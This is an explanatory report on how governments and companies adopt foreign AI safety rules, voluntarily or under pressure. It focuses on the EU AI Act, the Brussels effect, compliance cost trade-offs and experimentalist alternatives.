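# Adopting foreign AI safety standards by choice and under compulsion

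## What adopting a foreign standard means, and how choice shades into compulsion

Adopting a foreign AI safety standard means taking up a rule, an institution or a way of working that was developed in another country to make AI systems safe. A government does this when it passes a law modelled on another country's, and a company does it when it follows a law or code from outside its home country. Some adopters chose freely, while others faced a fine, the loss of a market or a stalled application to join the European Union. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which was the case, and much of the disagreement over whether one country's AI rules can or should become everyone's is about whether adopters had a choice.

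A "standard" in this report can be a law, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can also be a technical standard, a document in which a standards body sets out how to do a job such as managing the risks of an AI product. A technical standard binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it. A standard can also be an institution, such as an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain founded one in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Finally, it can be a company practice, such as the frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

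Adoption also means different things for states and developers. A state that copies a foreign law can revise its copy, but a developer that follows one can't amend it and has to keep up with every change the foreign legislature makes.

### From drawing lessons to direct imposition

Political scientists call the general process policy transfer. In *Learning from abroad*, Dolowitz and Marsh (2000) define it as using knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas from one political setting to develop the same kinds of thing in another. They place cases on a continuum according to how freely the adopter acted.

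Lesson-drawing is at the voluntary end of the range from choice to compulsion. A government notices a problem, looks at how others have dealt with it, works out what would carry over and adapts it to local conditions. In the pure version the government knows everything relevant, but realistically it has a few weeks, a handful of foreign examples and a partial idea of how well they worked. Adoption is slightly less voluntary when nobody demands it but the government feels that it has to act, perhaps because it wants other states to accept it as a serious participant.

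Obligated transfer comes next, where a treaty that the state has already joined requires the policy. Norway is in roughly this position with the AI Act, because it is outside the EU but the European Economic Area agreement commits it to taking over most single-market law. Conditionality follows, where an outside party offers something the state wants (a loan, trade access, membership) and requires the policy in return. Direct imposition is at the far end of the range and means that a stronger power installs the policy whatever the state thinks of it. Military occupations have produced examples, but it is hard to find one in AI policy.

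*Learning from abroad* and its 1996 predecessor gave researchers a set of questions to ask about policy transfer. But *Politics, Power and Policy transfer*, a review of this literature, cites Evans and Davies's complaint that a framework broad enough to classify every possible transfer does not explain any of them. That seems right, but it matters less if the scale is used only to sort cases.

Specialists disagree about where conditionality falls between choice and compulsion. The same review counts some conditional aid as consensual because the government and the lender negotiated the targets together, but adds that this depends on how strong each side was in the negotiation. It calls this middle ground "weighted bargaining". Both sides can refuse, but one can do so more easily, as is the case in much AI rule-taking.

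The review also warns that the softer and more voluntary a transfer is, the harder it is to measure what the adopter took. A borrowed idea may leave only a resemblance, without the treaty clause or licence condition that documents an imposed law. Counts of documented transfers will therefore tend to miss the voluntary ones.

### Four reasons why policies spread

The continuum sorts adoptions by pressure, while the related literature on policy diffusion sorts them by why one government's decision influences another's, usually using four mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion.

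Learning means that a government changes its mind because of how a policy worked elsewhere. Brazil's AI bill is a plausible case. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, its drafters took a framework inspired by the AI Act and tried to strengthen its protection of fundamental rights, which suggests that they thought about the model before adopting it. But learning in the strict sense requires results, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the largest part of the law, do not yet apply anywhere. So far, foreign legislators can study only the rollout. The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed those rules, acknowledges that technical standards and national authorities arrived late and that this made compliance more burdensome than expected. A legislature that read this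 and scheduled its own rules to take effect after the standards were ready would be learning from Europe without copying it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, describes a theory of governance along these lines, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and jurisdictions work out their rules through open-ended cooperation.

Emulation means copying a policy because respectable states have it. Chile is the usual AI example. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported in June that an AI bill was before Chile's Congress, one of several such initiatives in Latin America, and that many countries were asking whether to take inspiration from the EU, the United States or neither. The text of a bill cannot show whether Chile's drafters wanted the standing that goes with a European-style law or simply found the European arguments convincing.

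In competition, a government changes its rules because it fears losing investment or firms to places with different ones. The EU's own 2026 postponement is an example. A stated goal was to boost Europe's competitiveness, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, published when the EU institutions struck the deal. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also notes the language of "burden reduction" around the measure, though she considers the changes more cosmetic than real. Competition was probably only part of the reason for the postponement, since the late standards were a practical obstacle with or without foreign rivals.

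Coercion covers threats and promises by a stronger party. For example, a state that wants to join the EU must adopt EU law, which now includes the AI Act. Some scholars would not count such conditionality as diffusion. *Transnational diffusion* in principle restricts diffusion to cases where governments influence one another as equals. *Policy Diffusion* describes most of the processes in the literature as versions of the other three mechanisms.

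*Transnational diffusion* also distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is an outcome. Two governments may end up with similar institutes because each reacted separately to the arrival of ChatGPT, in which case neither adopted anything from the other.

Aydin notes in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* that researchers often struggle to tell whether a policy with a foreign origin reflects a trade deal, unreflective imitation or real study of another country's experience.

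### One law, several kinds of adopter

A single foreign law can work at several points on the scale from choice to compulsion at once. Graham Greenleaf, an independent scholar who has examined the AI Act's influence abroad, gives the clearest account of this. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to regulate global markets on its own, but people now use it for almost any spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes four things that the phrase conflates.

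One is extraterritorial application. The AI Act binds some companies outside the EU directly, through two provisions. A provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market has to comply wherever it has its offices. So does a provider or user of an AI system in a third country if people in the EU use the system's output. (A general-purpose model, in the Act's terms, is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks; the models behind chatbots are the familiar case.)

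In legislative emulation, by contrast, another country's parliament writes a law that resembles the EU's. Chile's Congress, for example, can drop any article it dislikes, because the EU has no authority over it. Greenleaf uses "emulation" more broadly than diffusion scholars do, to cover substantial copying from any motive.

His remaining categories are de facto corporate adoption and adoption through international agreements and standards. In the first, companies extend an EU rule to their operations elsewhere although no law requires it. He gives the AI developer Anthropic as an example. In the second, the EU gets its ideas into a Council of Europe convention or an international technical standard, which other countries then implement.

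The AI Act can bind a developer in California but serve only as a model for a legislator in Santiago. This distinction helps with the dispute over whether EU standards spread by coercion. Bradford, whom Greenleaf quotes, holds that market forces are often enough to spread them and that the EU need not coerce anyone. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, disagrees. Its *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the Brussels effect "a form of coercion" that works through extraterritorial enforcement and trade dependence. The charge has some force where fines enforce the rule, but it needs much more evidence where a parliament has copied a law that nobody could have made it pass.

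### The main instruments

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about AI-generated content and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Its requirements take effect in stages, and the timetable changed in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

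| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
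| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

The two sets of high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, so they have been delayed by sixteen and twelve months respectively. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready, and that companies should not count on another extension. It also points out that much of the Act already applies. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%.

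The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. No provider has to sign the Code, but the duties behind it are compulsory, and a provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets them by some other adequate means, as the Dutch law firm AKD explains in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

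Signing the Code brings practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and a signatory that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers in August 2026 and calls technical dialogue with the companies its "first tool of choice".

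The other instruments are voluntary and carry no penalties of their own. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews that control how an organisation uses AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage) and has no certification. A legislature can still give such documents legal weight. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a possible defence to companies that followed either one.

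At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No law enforces these promises. A year later, the EU wrote a duty to adopt a safety framework into the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies had started the practice and spread it through a voluntary pledge, and it was now part of one way to comply with a binding law, the EU AI Act.

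### What would refusal have cost?

We can judge how voluntary an adoption was by asking what the adopter would have lost by refusing, if everything else had stayed the same, and who would have imposed that loss. Legal penalties count, as do losses that another party threatened or attached as a condition, but missing out on a good idea does not. The adoption was voluntary if refusing would have brought no such loss. Otherwise it was compelled to some degree, depending on how large the loss was and what alternatives the adopter had.

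Dolowitz and Marsh built their scale for governments, so applying it to companies is partly an analogy. Five cases fall on the scale as follows.

| Case | Cost of refusing | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state applying to join the EU adopts the AI Act | Slower or failed accession | Conditionality |
| A US developer that sells in the EU follows the Act there | A fine, or withdrawal from the market | Obligated transfer |
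| A firm with no EU sales follows the Act | None | Lesson-drawing |
| A state copies another's AI safety institute | None, or some loss of standing | Lesson-drawing, perhaps with a sense of necessity |
| A chip buyer accepts the terms of an export licence | No chips from that supplier | Conditionality, at the harder end |

Saying that the US developer "adopted the EU's rules" combines three decisions, each with different consequences for refusing. The company is compelled to comply with the Act inside Europe. Its signature on the Code is formally voluntary because refusing brings no fine, although refusing does mean more work to prove compliance. If the company also applies the same safety measures to its American customers, EU law does not punish it for stopping. Stopping would, however, bring the expense of running two versions of its process. That expense depends on divisibility, meaning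 how cheaply a firm can follow one standard in one market and another elsewhere.

The Act may bind even the firm without EU sales if people in the EU use its system's output. And if the firm's largest customer sells in Europe and requires compliance in the contract, the firm would lose that contract by refusing. Its choice is then no longer free, even though it has never dealt with a European regulator.

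Both the EU candidate state and the chip buyer face conditionality, but of different kinds. The EU offers the candidate something it did not have before and sets conditions for getting it. A government that licenses chip exports sets conditions on a sale that might otherwise have gone ahead without them. Most people would call the chip case more coercive, even if the candidate has more at stake. How coercive it is also depends on whether the buyer can get comparable chips elsewhere.

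The test is weak because nobody can observe what would have happened if the adopter had refused. Officials may present a decision made under pressure as their own idea, and executives may blame a foreign law for something they meant to do anyway. The test also doesn't show whether the adopter was willing. A developer that would face a heavy fine for refusing may agree with the whole rule, in which case it would have complied without the threat.

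Whether adoption is voluntary can also depend on the date. An American company that sells recruitment software in Europe and already meets the high-risk requirements in October 2026 does so voluntarily, because it would face no penalty under those provisions for ignoring them. From 2 December 2027, new products of the same kind must comply. A version already on the market before that date is exempt unless the company significantly changes its design.

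## The view that market access spreads foreign standards

People who expect a Brussels effect think that many American companies that sell recruitment software in Europe will also sell the European version to employers in Ohio, because one product is cheaper to build and maintain than two. The AI Act does not require them to do this when the employer has nothing to do with Europe.

On this view, the EU can spread a rule without a treaty and without persuading another government, simply by regulating sales to its own 450 million consumers. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction with this kind of unilateral influence across many fields, from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment. She also argued that markets, other states and international institutions could do little to constrain it.

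### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that an EU rule spreads only when five conditions are met. Each condition removes a way for companies to avoid the rule or confine it to Europe.

The market has to be large enough that companies would rather obey its rules than leave. Nobody has a rigorous estimate of Europe's share of the AI market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which applies Bradford's theory to AI in detail, used several rough methods and concluded that the share was probably at least 15%.

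The regulator needs the capacity to write workable rules and enforce them. If a rule is not enforced, companies can ignore it even in Europe, and then they have no compliant version to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a mixed enforcement record under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. That year the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved.

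The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, at least in some respect. A company that operates in many countries can comply with every country's rules by following the strictest ones, provided that these don't conflict with the others. If American rules were stricter than European ones, the company would design its worldwide version to meet them and could sell it in Europe without further changes.

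The theory also depends on consumers who won't leave a jurisdiction to avoid its rules. Someone in Lyon won't emigrate to get a cheaper AI tutor, so a company that wants this customer has to follow the rules that apply in France. A hedge fund, by contrast, can move its assets out of the EU if a rule makes a derivative more expensive there. Siegmann and Anderljung extend the condition to buyers who stay but stop buying, perhaps because a human employee now costs less than a compliant AI system.

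Finally, divisibility has to be low. A company that can cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else will do so, and the rule then won't affect what it sells elsewhere. When Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla used a software update to remove some Autopilot functions from European cars and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Market size, regulatory capacity and immobile consumers explain why companies comply inside Europe. Strictness means companies must do more there than other countries require, and low divisibility gives them a reason to do the extra work abroad as well. Siegmann and Anderljung add that the same companies must sell in several regions, a requirement Bradford had not discussed. EU chemicals rules influenced practice abroad because the chemical industry is global, but EU rules for the metal industry did not, because most metal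 firms sell regionally.

### When one version is cheaper than two

A company facing a new EU rule must decide whether European sales are still worth having after paying for compliance. The Commission estimated that the draft AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung expected large companies to comply and keep selling in Europe, while smaller ones might enter the market later or not at all.

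If the company stays, it must also decide whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere. The initial cost of compliance no longer affects that decision. For example, the Commission's study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that stays in Europe pays the set-up cost regardless of what it sells in other markets.

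It therefore compares the costs that still depend on its choice. Let D be the yearly cost of running a separate version for the rest of the world, C the yearly cost of applying the EU rule there too, and L the yearly profit it loses if customers outside Europe like the compliant version less. It keeps one version worldwide if

D > C + L

This simplifies Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, which also includes the cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' laws. The figures below are hypothetical.

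| Situation (€ million a year) | D | C | L | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate version requires a second model | 12 | 8 | 0 | One version, by 4 |
| A separate version requires only a different set of documents | 1 | 8 | 0 | Two versions, by 7 |
| A second model; customers abroad dislike the compliant one | 12 | 8 | 6 | Two versions, by 2 |
| A second model; twice as many customers outside Europe | 12 | 16 | 0 | Two versions, by 4 |

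The case with twice as many customers assumes that C doubles while D stays the same. It shows why Europe's share of a company's sales matters as well as the size of the European market. L can also be negative, which favours a single version. For instance, buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU safety rules, as a sign of quality.

The cost of offering a second version depends mostly on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call early divergence "early forking". If a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train and maintain two models. A second version costs little if the company can comply by adjusting a finished model or adding a line to the user interface.

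C depends on whether compliance takes more work as the number of customers grows. Technical documentation takes almost no effort to share once written, whereas human oversight of an AI system may need more staff for every new market. AI companies may not always prefer a single version, because the work of complying can be much harder to copy than the software. Content moderation at Facebook is an example of such work, and one 2021 report suggested that the company employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators.

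### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung based their August 2022 forecasts on the Commission's 2021 draft. They expected a de facto effect mainly among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They thought it less likely among Chinese companies, most of which either sold only at home or already made different products for foreign markets. Their expectations also varied by type of system.

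| System or duty in the draft Act | Forecast of a de facto effect | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely where the duties are new | Many of these products already sell worldwide in one version |
| Hiring, firing and allocating work | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers value compliance and how regional the market is |
| Biometric identification; legal software | Possible | Buyers may want the strictest standard for a controversial use |
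| Credit scoring, education, policing, utilities | Unlikely | Markets are regional, or the buyer is a government |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance may require changes in training |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some | Depends on whether customers value disclosure |
| Banned practices | Mostly unlikely | Companies can simply keep the product out of Europe |

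Medical devices are one of the strongest cases for this view. Manufacturers spend much of their development budget on studies of safety and effectiveness, and making a second version of a device might force them to repeat those studies. The big European and American markets also have the strictest rules, so a device that satisfies both can usually be sold in many other countries.

Within the high-risk category, they thought the duties on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. They thought risk management was also likely to spread, because a company that sets up a new process will often use it everywhere. They were less sure about the duties on training data. Changing the data means changing the system early in its development, which makes a second version expensive and gives companies a reason to keep only one. But the draft also called for data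 that reflected the place where the system would operate. If that meant training on European data, companies would need a separate European system anyway.

The forecast for general-purpose models depended partly on whether the Act would cover them, since the Commission's draft had no rules for them. The final Act includes such rules, so the forecast is now stronger than it was in 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung also described an indirect route through contracts. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model might find it hard to comply without the model developer's help, and could pay for that help. The developer could also refuse such customers. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, its main language model at the time, prohibited applications that helped to decide who got a job or a loan.

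These predictions apply to fewer AI systems than the term "global standard" suggests. The Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk, and many of the high-risk uses it listed are by governments. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so nobody can check the forecasts about them. Only evidence of what developers have done so far can show whether they run separate versions.

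### A narrower forecast

Alex Engler had published a more cautious analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, with Brookings in June 2022. He agreed that the effect would be clear for AI in regulated products, since it costs a factory less to make every unit the same. For AI that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or admit to a course, he expected a strong effect only on international online platforms.

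Engler used LinkedIn as his example of a platform. Its algorithms for recommending jobs and candidates learn from a worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily separate out a European model. A developer that builds CV-screening tools for individual employers, however, already makes different models for different jobs and languages, so it can apply the Act to the European ones alone. Once it had written the code to log performance, it might keep logs everywhere, but Engler saw no reason to assume that it would also pay for human oversight or careful data cleaning where no regulator required them.

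Siegmann and Anderljung accepted the LinkedIn argument for duties that require fundamental changes. They replied that a platform could meet other duties with shallow changes for European users only, such as filtering a model's output.

Siegmann and Anderljung also disagreed with Engler about chatbots. Both sides agreed that a notice telling users they were talking to a machine would cost almost nothing. Engler concluded that most websites would show it to all visitors, although apps made for particular countries might not. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that showing it only to Europeans would cost almost nothing either. C and D are therefore both close to zero, so the outcome depends on L. The notice spreads if customers elsewhere like being told, or would resent finding out that only Europeans are. Siegmann and Anderljung's argument seems better, but the duty has applied only since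 August 2026, so there has been little time to check it.

Writing for Brookings, Engler also questioned how European the resulting rules would be. The EU can insist on having rules for AI in products, but the Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. These bodies work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments can influence the drafting.

A defender of the Brussels effect can answer that the rules would still spread. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term for any diffusion of EU rules, whether through markets or international bodies. This answer keeps the prediction that the rules will spread but gives up part of Bradford's claim that the EU sets them unilaterally. It also brings the theory closer to Crum's alternative of open-ended cooperation between jurisdictions.

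### How company practice could become foreign law

A de jure effect occurs when other governments pass laws like Europe's. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for it:

- A government may copy the EU's law as a blueprint because it expects the law to serve its own aims.
- The EU may promote its approach in negotiations and in international standards bodies.
- Companies that already follow the EU rule may lobby their own governments to adopt it.
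- The EU may attach conditions, for example by giving easier market access to countries with equivalent rules.

For AI, they thought copying and international bodies were the most likely channels. They considered conditions implausible because the draft Act reached less far beyond Europe than the GDPR. They expected the most influence in smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU. They also expected more influence in China than in the US federal government, but did not expect the rules to restrict the Chinese state's own use of AI.

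The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one through lobbying. Suppose the exporter in the example above spends its €8 million a year on applying the EU rule to American customers, while a rival that sells only in America spends nothing. If Congress makes the rule law, the rival's costs rise and the exporter's stay about the same, so the exporter has a reason to lobby for the law. The decision is also easier for Congress, because part of the industry has already paid to comply.

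A company that runs two versions, by contrast, has good reason to lobby against a similar law at home, because it would have to give up the cheaper version it made for that market. The argument from lobbying therefore holds only where companies have already chosen a single version.

Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of this channel in the history of EU regulation. Companies in the EU's environmental management scheme, EMAS, worked with the green movement to promote it, and the international standard ISO 14001 followed in 1996. This is a weak precedent for AI because no foreign legislature copied a binding EU rule. EMAS was voluntary, though the Commission could have made it compulsory, and ISO 14001 is a technical standard. Senior executives at Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for an American privacy law after the GDPR took effect, but it was hard to tell whether their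 companies seriously lobbied for one.

The same channel has worked more often for California, whose standards have repeatedly spread to US federal law. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought that EU-style AI rules would most plausibly reach federal law through the states. They expected companies to oppose a state law at first but, once they had to comply with it, to ask for a federal one.

Laws similar to Europe's do not prove that Europe influenced them, as Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge. California passed a law requiring certain bots to identify themselves in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed a similar duty. If other countries now adopt one, California may have influenced them more than Europe did.

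### Why its defenders call this voluntary

In this account, companies apply European rules elsewhere to save money, whether or not they think highly of European law. Defenders of the theory call this voluntary because no authority makes companies apply the rules outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung define a de facto effect as companies voluntarily following EU rules in places that do not require it. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, a short account of Bradford's article, distinguishes this market process from agreements between governments and from coercion by sanctions or the threat of them.

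This is a reasonable use of the word if the test is the consequences of refusing. Running a second version for Ohio would cost the company money, but no government imposed that cost to punish refusal.

Critics can object that the company would not need a second version if the EU had not passed the rule, so the EU is responsible for the cost. Even the sympathetic Brookings analysis is inconsistent on this point, describing the effect as working "not through coercion" but later mentioning its "more coercive side". The EU has changed what the company's options cost, but any government that regulates a large market does the same. If this counted as coercion, hardly any business decision would be voluntary.

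The commercial motive makes this kind of adoption fragile. A company that applies the rule abroad only because a second model would cost €12 million a year will reconsider if better tools reduce that cost to €5 million, even if the EU changes nothing.

### Friction and resistance

Marco Almada doubts that the AI Act will spread as widely as the GDPR did. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* he accepts the Brussels effect as one possible mechanism and adds several others. The Act applies directly to some companies abroad, and the EU can press its views in treaty negotiations, train foreign regulators or help build their institutions. He also describes two kinds of obstacle, which he calls friction and active resistance.

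Existing circumstances hinder the Act's spread to other countries. Almada and Anca Radu have argued that the Act is not necessarily stricter than other countries' laws, partly because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights. If so, a company that follows the Act might still break the law elsewhere. Many governments also lack the legal and technical experts to run the Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so they could not reproduce the law.

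Resistance to EU-style rules is deliberate. Companies may use their influence against the rules if they find them too burdensome or can avoid them by making separate products. Legislators who want digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own digital rules and infrastructure, may prefer a local solution or another ally's model.

The point about strictness is a problem for the cost comparison. Siegmann and Anderljung assumed for simplicity that any product complying with EU law also complies with every other law, but recognised that incompatible rules would weaken the effect. If another country's law already forces a company to build a separate version, the company has less reason to apply the EU rule there, because it has to pay for the separate version anyway.

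Proponents of this view have a partial reply. The EU's rules need to be stricter than other countries' rules only in some respects, and a country with no AI law has no rules that could conflict with them. A multinational can also sell its European version in a country whose ministries are short of experts. The obstacles Almada identifies are therefore more serious for the de jure effect, which requires a legislature to act, than for the de facto effect.

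They do, however, count against Bradford's claim that other states can do little. A foreign government can pass a law that no EU-compliant product satisfies, and companies would then have to make a separate version for its market. Almada does not expect such conflicts everywhere, because regulators share many concepts. The AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States and Japan.

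## The view that states should choose and adapt foreign rules for themselves

A government can adopt part of the AI Act without the rest. It can copy the ban on social scoring, leave out the duties on high-risk systems and take its method for testing new products from elsewhere. Several writers on AI policy think governments should choose rules this way, and they give two different reasons.

One reason for states to choose and adapt foreign rules themselves is that nobody has shown which AI rules work, so it makes sense for countries to try different ones and compare the results. The other is that people should decide which rules they live under, especially if they have to pay for them. If ten years of data proved that the AI Act prevented harm cheaply, the first reason would support copying it, but Guatemalans could still object that they had no say in it.

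### Governing by trial and comparison

The argument from knowledge draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. As Crum describes it, the theory covers situations in which independent jurisdictions face the same problem, are deeply uncertain about how to solve it and have no central authority over them. The jurisdictions share broad aims, or "framework goals", such as safety and innovation in the case of AI. Each chooses its own priorities and policies, monitors the others' efforts and results, and copies what seems to work.

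Suppose Canada requires outside audits of hiring software, while Japan asks companies to publish their own test results. After three years the Canadian audits have caught more discriminatory systems, but several small suppliers have left the market. South Korea could then adopt the audits with an exemption for small suppliers, and Canada might copy the exemption. Each regulator first has to judge whether the other country is similar enough for the policy to work at home. The countries may eventually settle on the same rule, or keep different ones because their circumstances differ.

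Crum places experimentalism and the Brussels effect on a spectrum. At one extreme, everyone recognises the EU as the world's rule-setter. Further along, the EU is one regulator among several, and other countries influence its rules as much as it influences theirs. An experimentalist can therefore accept that the AI Act will influence other countries while expecting them to copy only parts of it.

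### Is the AI Act itself an experiment?

Crum applied the theory to the AI Act in August 2025, when it was too early to measure the Act's effect abroad, so he asked whether AI and the Act have the features that each theory requires. He gave two reasons for favouring experimentalism.

The first is the uncertainty of AI. Privacy and defamation were legal problems long before the internet, so the EU could build its earlier digital rules on established law. AI makes these problems worse and adds less familiar ones, such as autonomous weapons, the loss of skilled jobs and systems that might pursue purposes of their own. Legislators have to weigh AI's benefits against harms that nobody can estimate well. Companies also have a reason to want regulation, since they can't fully win customers' trust on their own. Crum concludes that governments everywhere have reason to regulate AI, but that none can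 be sure how.

Crum also argues that large online platforms are hard to leave because so many other people and businesses rely on them, whereas AI applications work more like plug-ins, and a customer can replace one model with another. He therefore expects a fragmented market in which companies can easily adapt their products to each country's rules. This argument is more convincing for hiring tools or car software than for the most advanced general-purpose models, which few companies can afford to train, let alone in two versions.

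His second reason is the content of the Act. It has some clear, substantive rules, including the bans, which Crum thinks other countries may well copy. But most of the Act is procedural. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, but has considerable freedom in how it does this as long as it documents and justifies its choices. In most cases it also assesses its own compliance. Standards bodies fill in the technical detail later. Fines come only after a long process in which the company can respond and fix the problem.

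The Act also combines two strategies. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum suggests that one strategy may come to dominate. For instance, if the AI Office made the underlying models safe enough, fewer risks would remain in the hiring tools that companies build on them. A foreign legislature that copied the whole Act would adopt both strategies before the EU has settled how much to rely on each.

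The EU's decision in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties fits this picture of a law still under revision. But experimentalism also requires regulators to compare results and change their rules in response, and Crum mostly shows that the Act leaves room for this. His evidence that governments share framework goals is also mixed. He cites the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which China and all the EU's member states supported but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

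Crum's article is also mainly a prediction that countries will copy selectively, which doesn't show that they should. The history of the Act gives some support to the view that they should. Its drafters added general-purpose models as a category only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A country that had copied the 2021 draft unchanged would have had no rules for these models, which soon dominated the debate.

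### Different rules for the same job

If states choose separately, their rules will differ, and companies and governments will need a way to handle the differences. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that rules can differ in form and still do the same job, which they call functional equivalence.

They studied 327 documents on AI that four international bodies published between 2015 and 2024: the African Union, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum whose members include the United States and China. They used a language model to help sort the documents by theme, then checked the quotations by hand. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and climate policy, but they preferred different tools. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours regulatory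 sandboxes, in which companies test a product in a controlled setting before using it widely. ASEAN asks organisations that deploy AI to have safeguards against discrimination, and the G20 calls for training data from many languages and cultures.

From this, Turobov and colleagues conclude that negotiators should stop asking partners to adopt identical laws and instead have each side show how its own rules achieve the agreed purpose. This is sensible advice, but their evidence doesn't establish that the rules are equivalent. Official documents show what governments hope to achieve, not whether a sandbox and a requirement for diverse data prevent wrongful loan refusals equally well.

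Turobov and colleagues also use the concept of functional equivalence too loosely when they apply it to data. The African Union wants states to control the data that passes through their networks, while APEC wants data to flow across borders. They call even these policies functionally equivalent, because each solves a problem its members face. By this definition, almost any two policies would be equivalent, as long as each suited the government that chose it.

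### Who writes the rules and who pays

Guatemala has no AI law, but a Guatemalan company that sells an AI product in Europe must follow the EU's AI Act and show that it does. Guatemalans elect nobody who votes on EU law. If the company then lobbied for the same rules at home, Guatemala could end up with a law written in Europe.

Europeans can also appeal to self-rule, since they are entitled to decide what companies may sell to them. The argument gives Guatemalans a strong claim to write the rules for Guatemala, but a much weaker one against rules for products sold in Europe. They could still reasonably ask the EU to consult them and to estimate a law's cost to poorer countries before passing it. If Guatemala's Congress debated the AI Act and freely chose to copy it, it would be exercising self-rule, even if the copy turned out badly.

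Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, examine who is absent when international AI rules are made. They define the "Global Majority" as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalisation. None of these countries was among the 16 signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention in July 2025, although five Latin American states had taken part in the negotiations. By their count, only four belong to the OECD, which wrote some of the most influential AI principles. Okolo and Raji argue that inviting countries to sign a finished agreement does not make up for excluding them from writing it.

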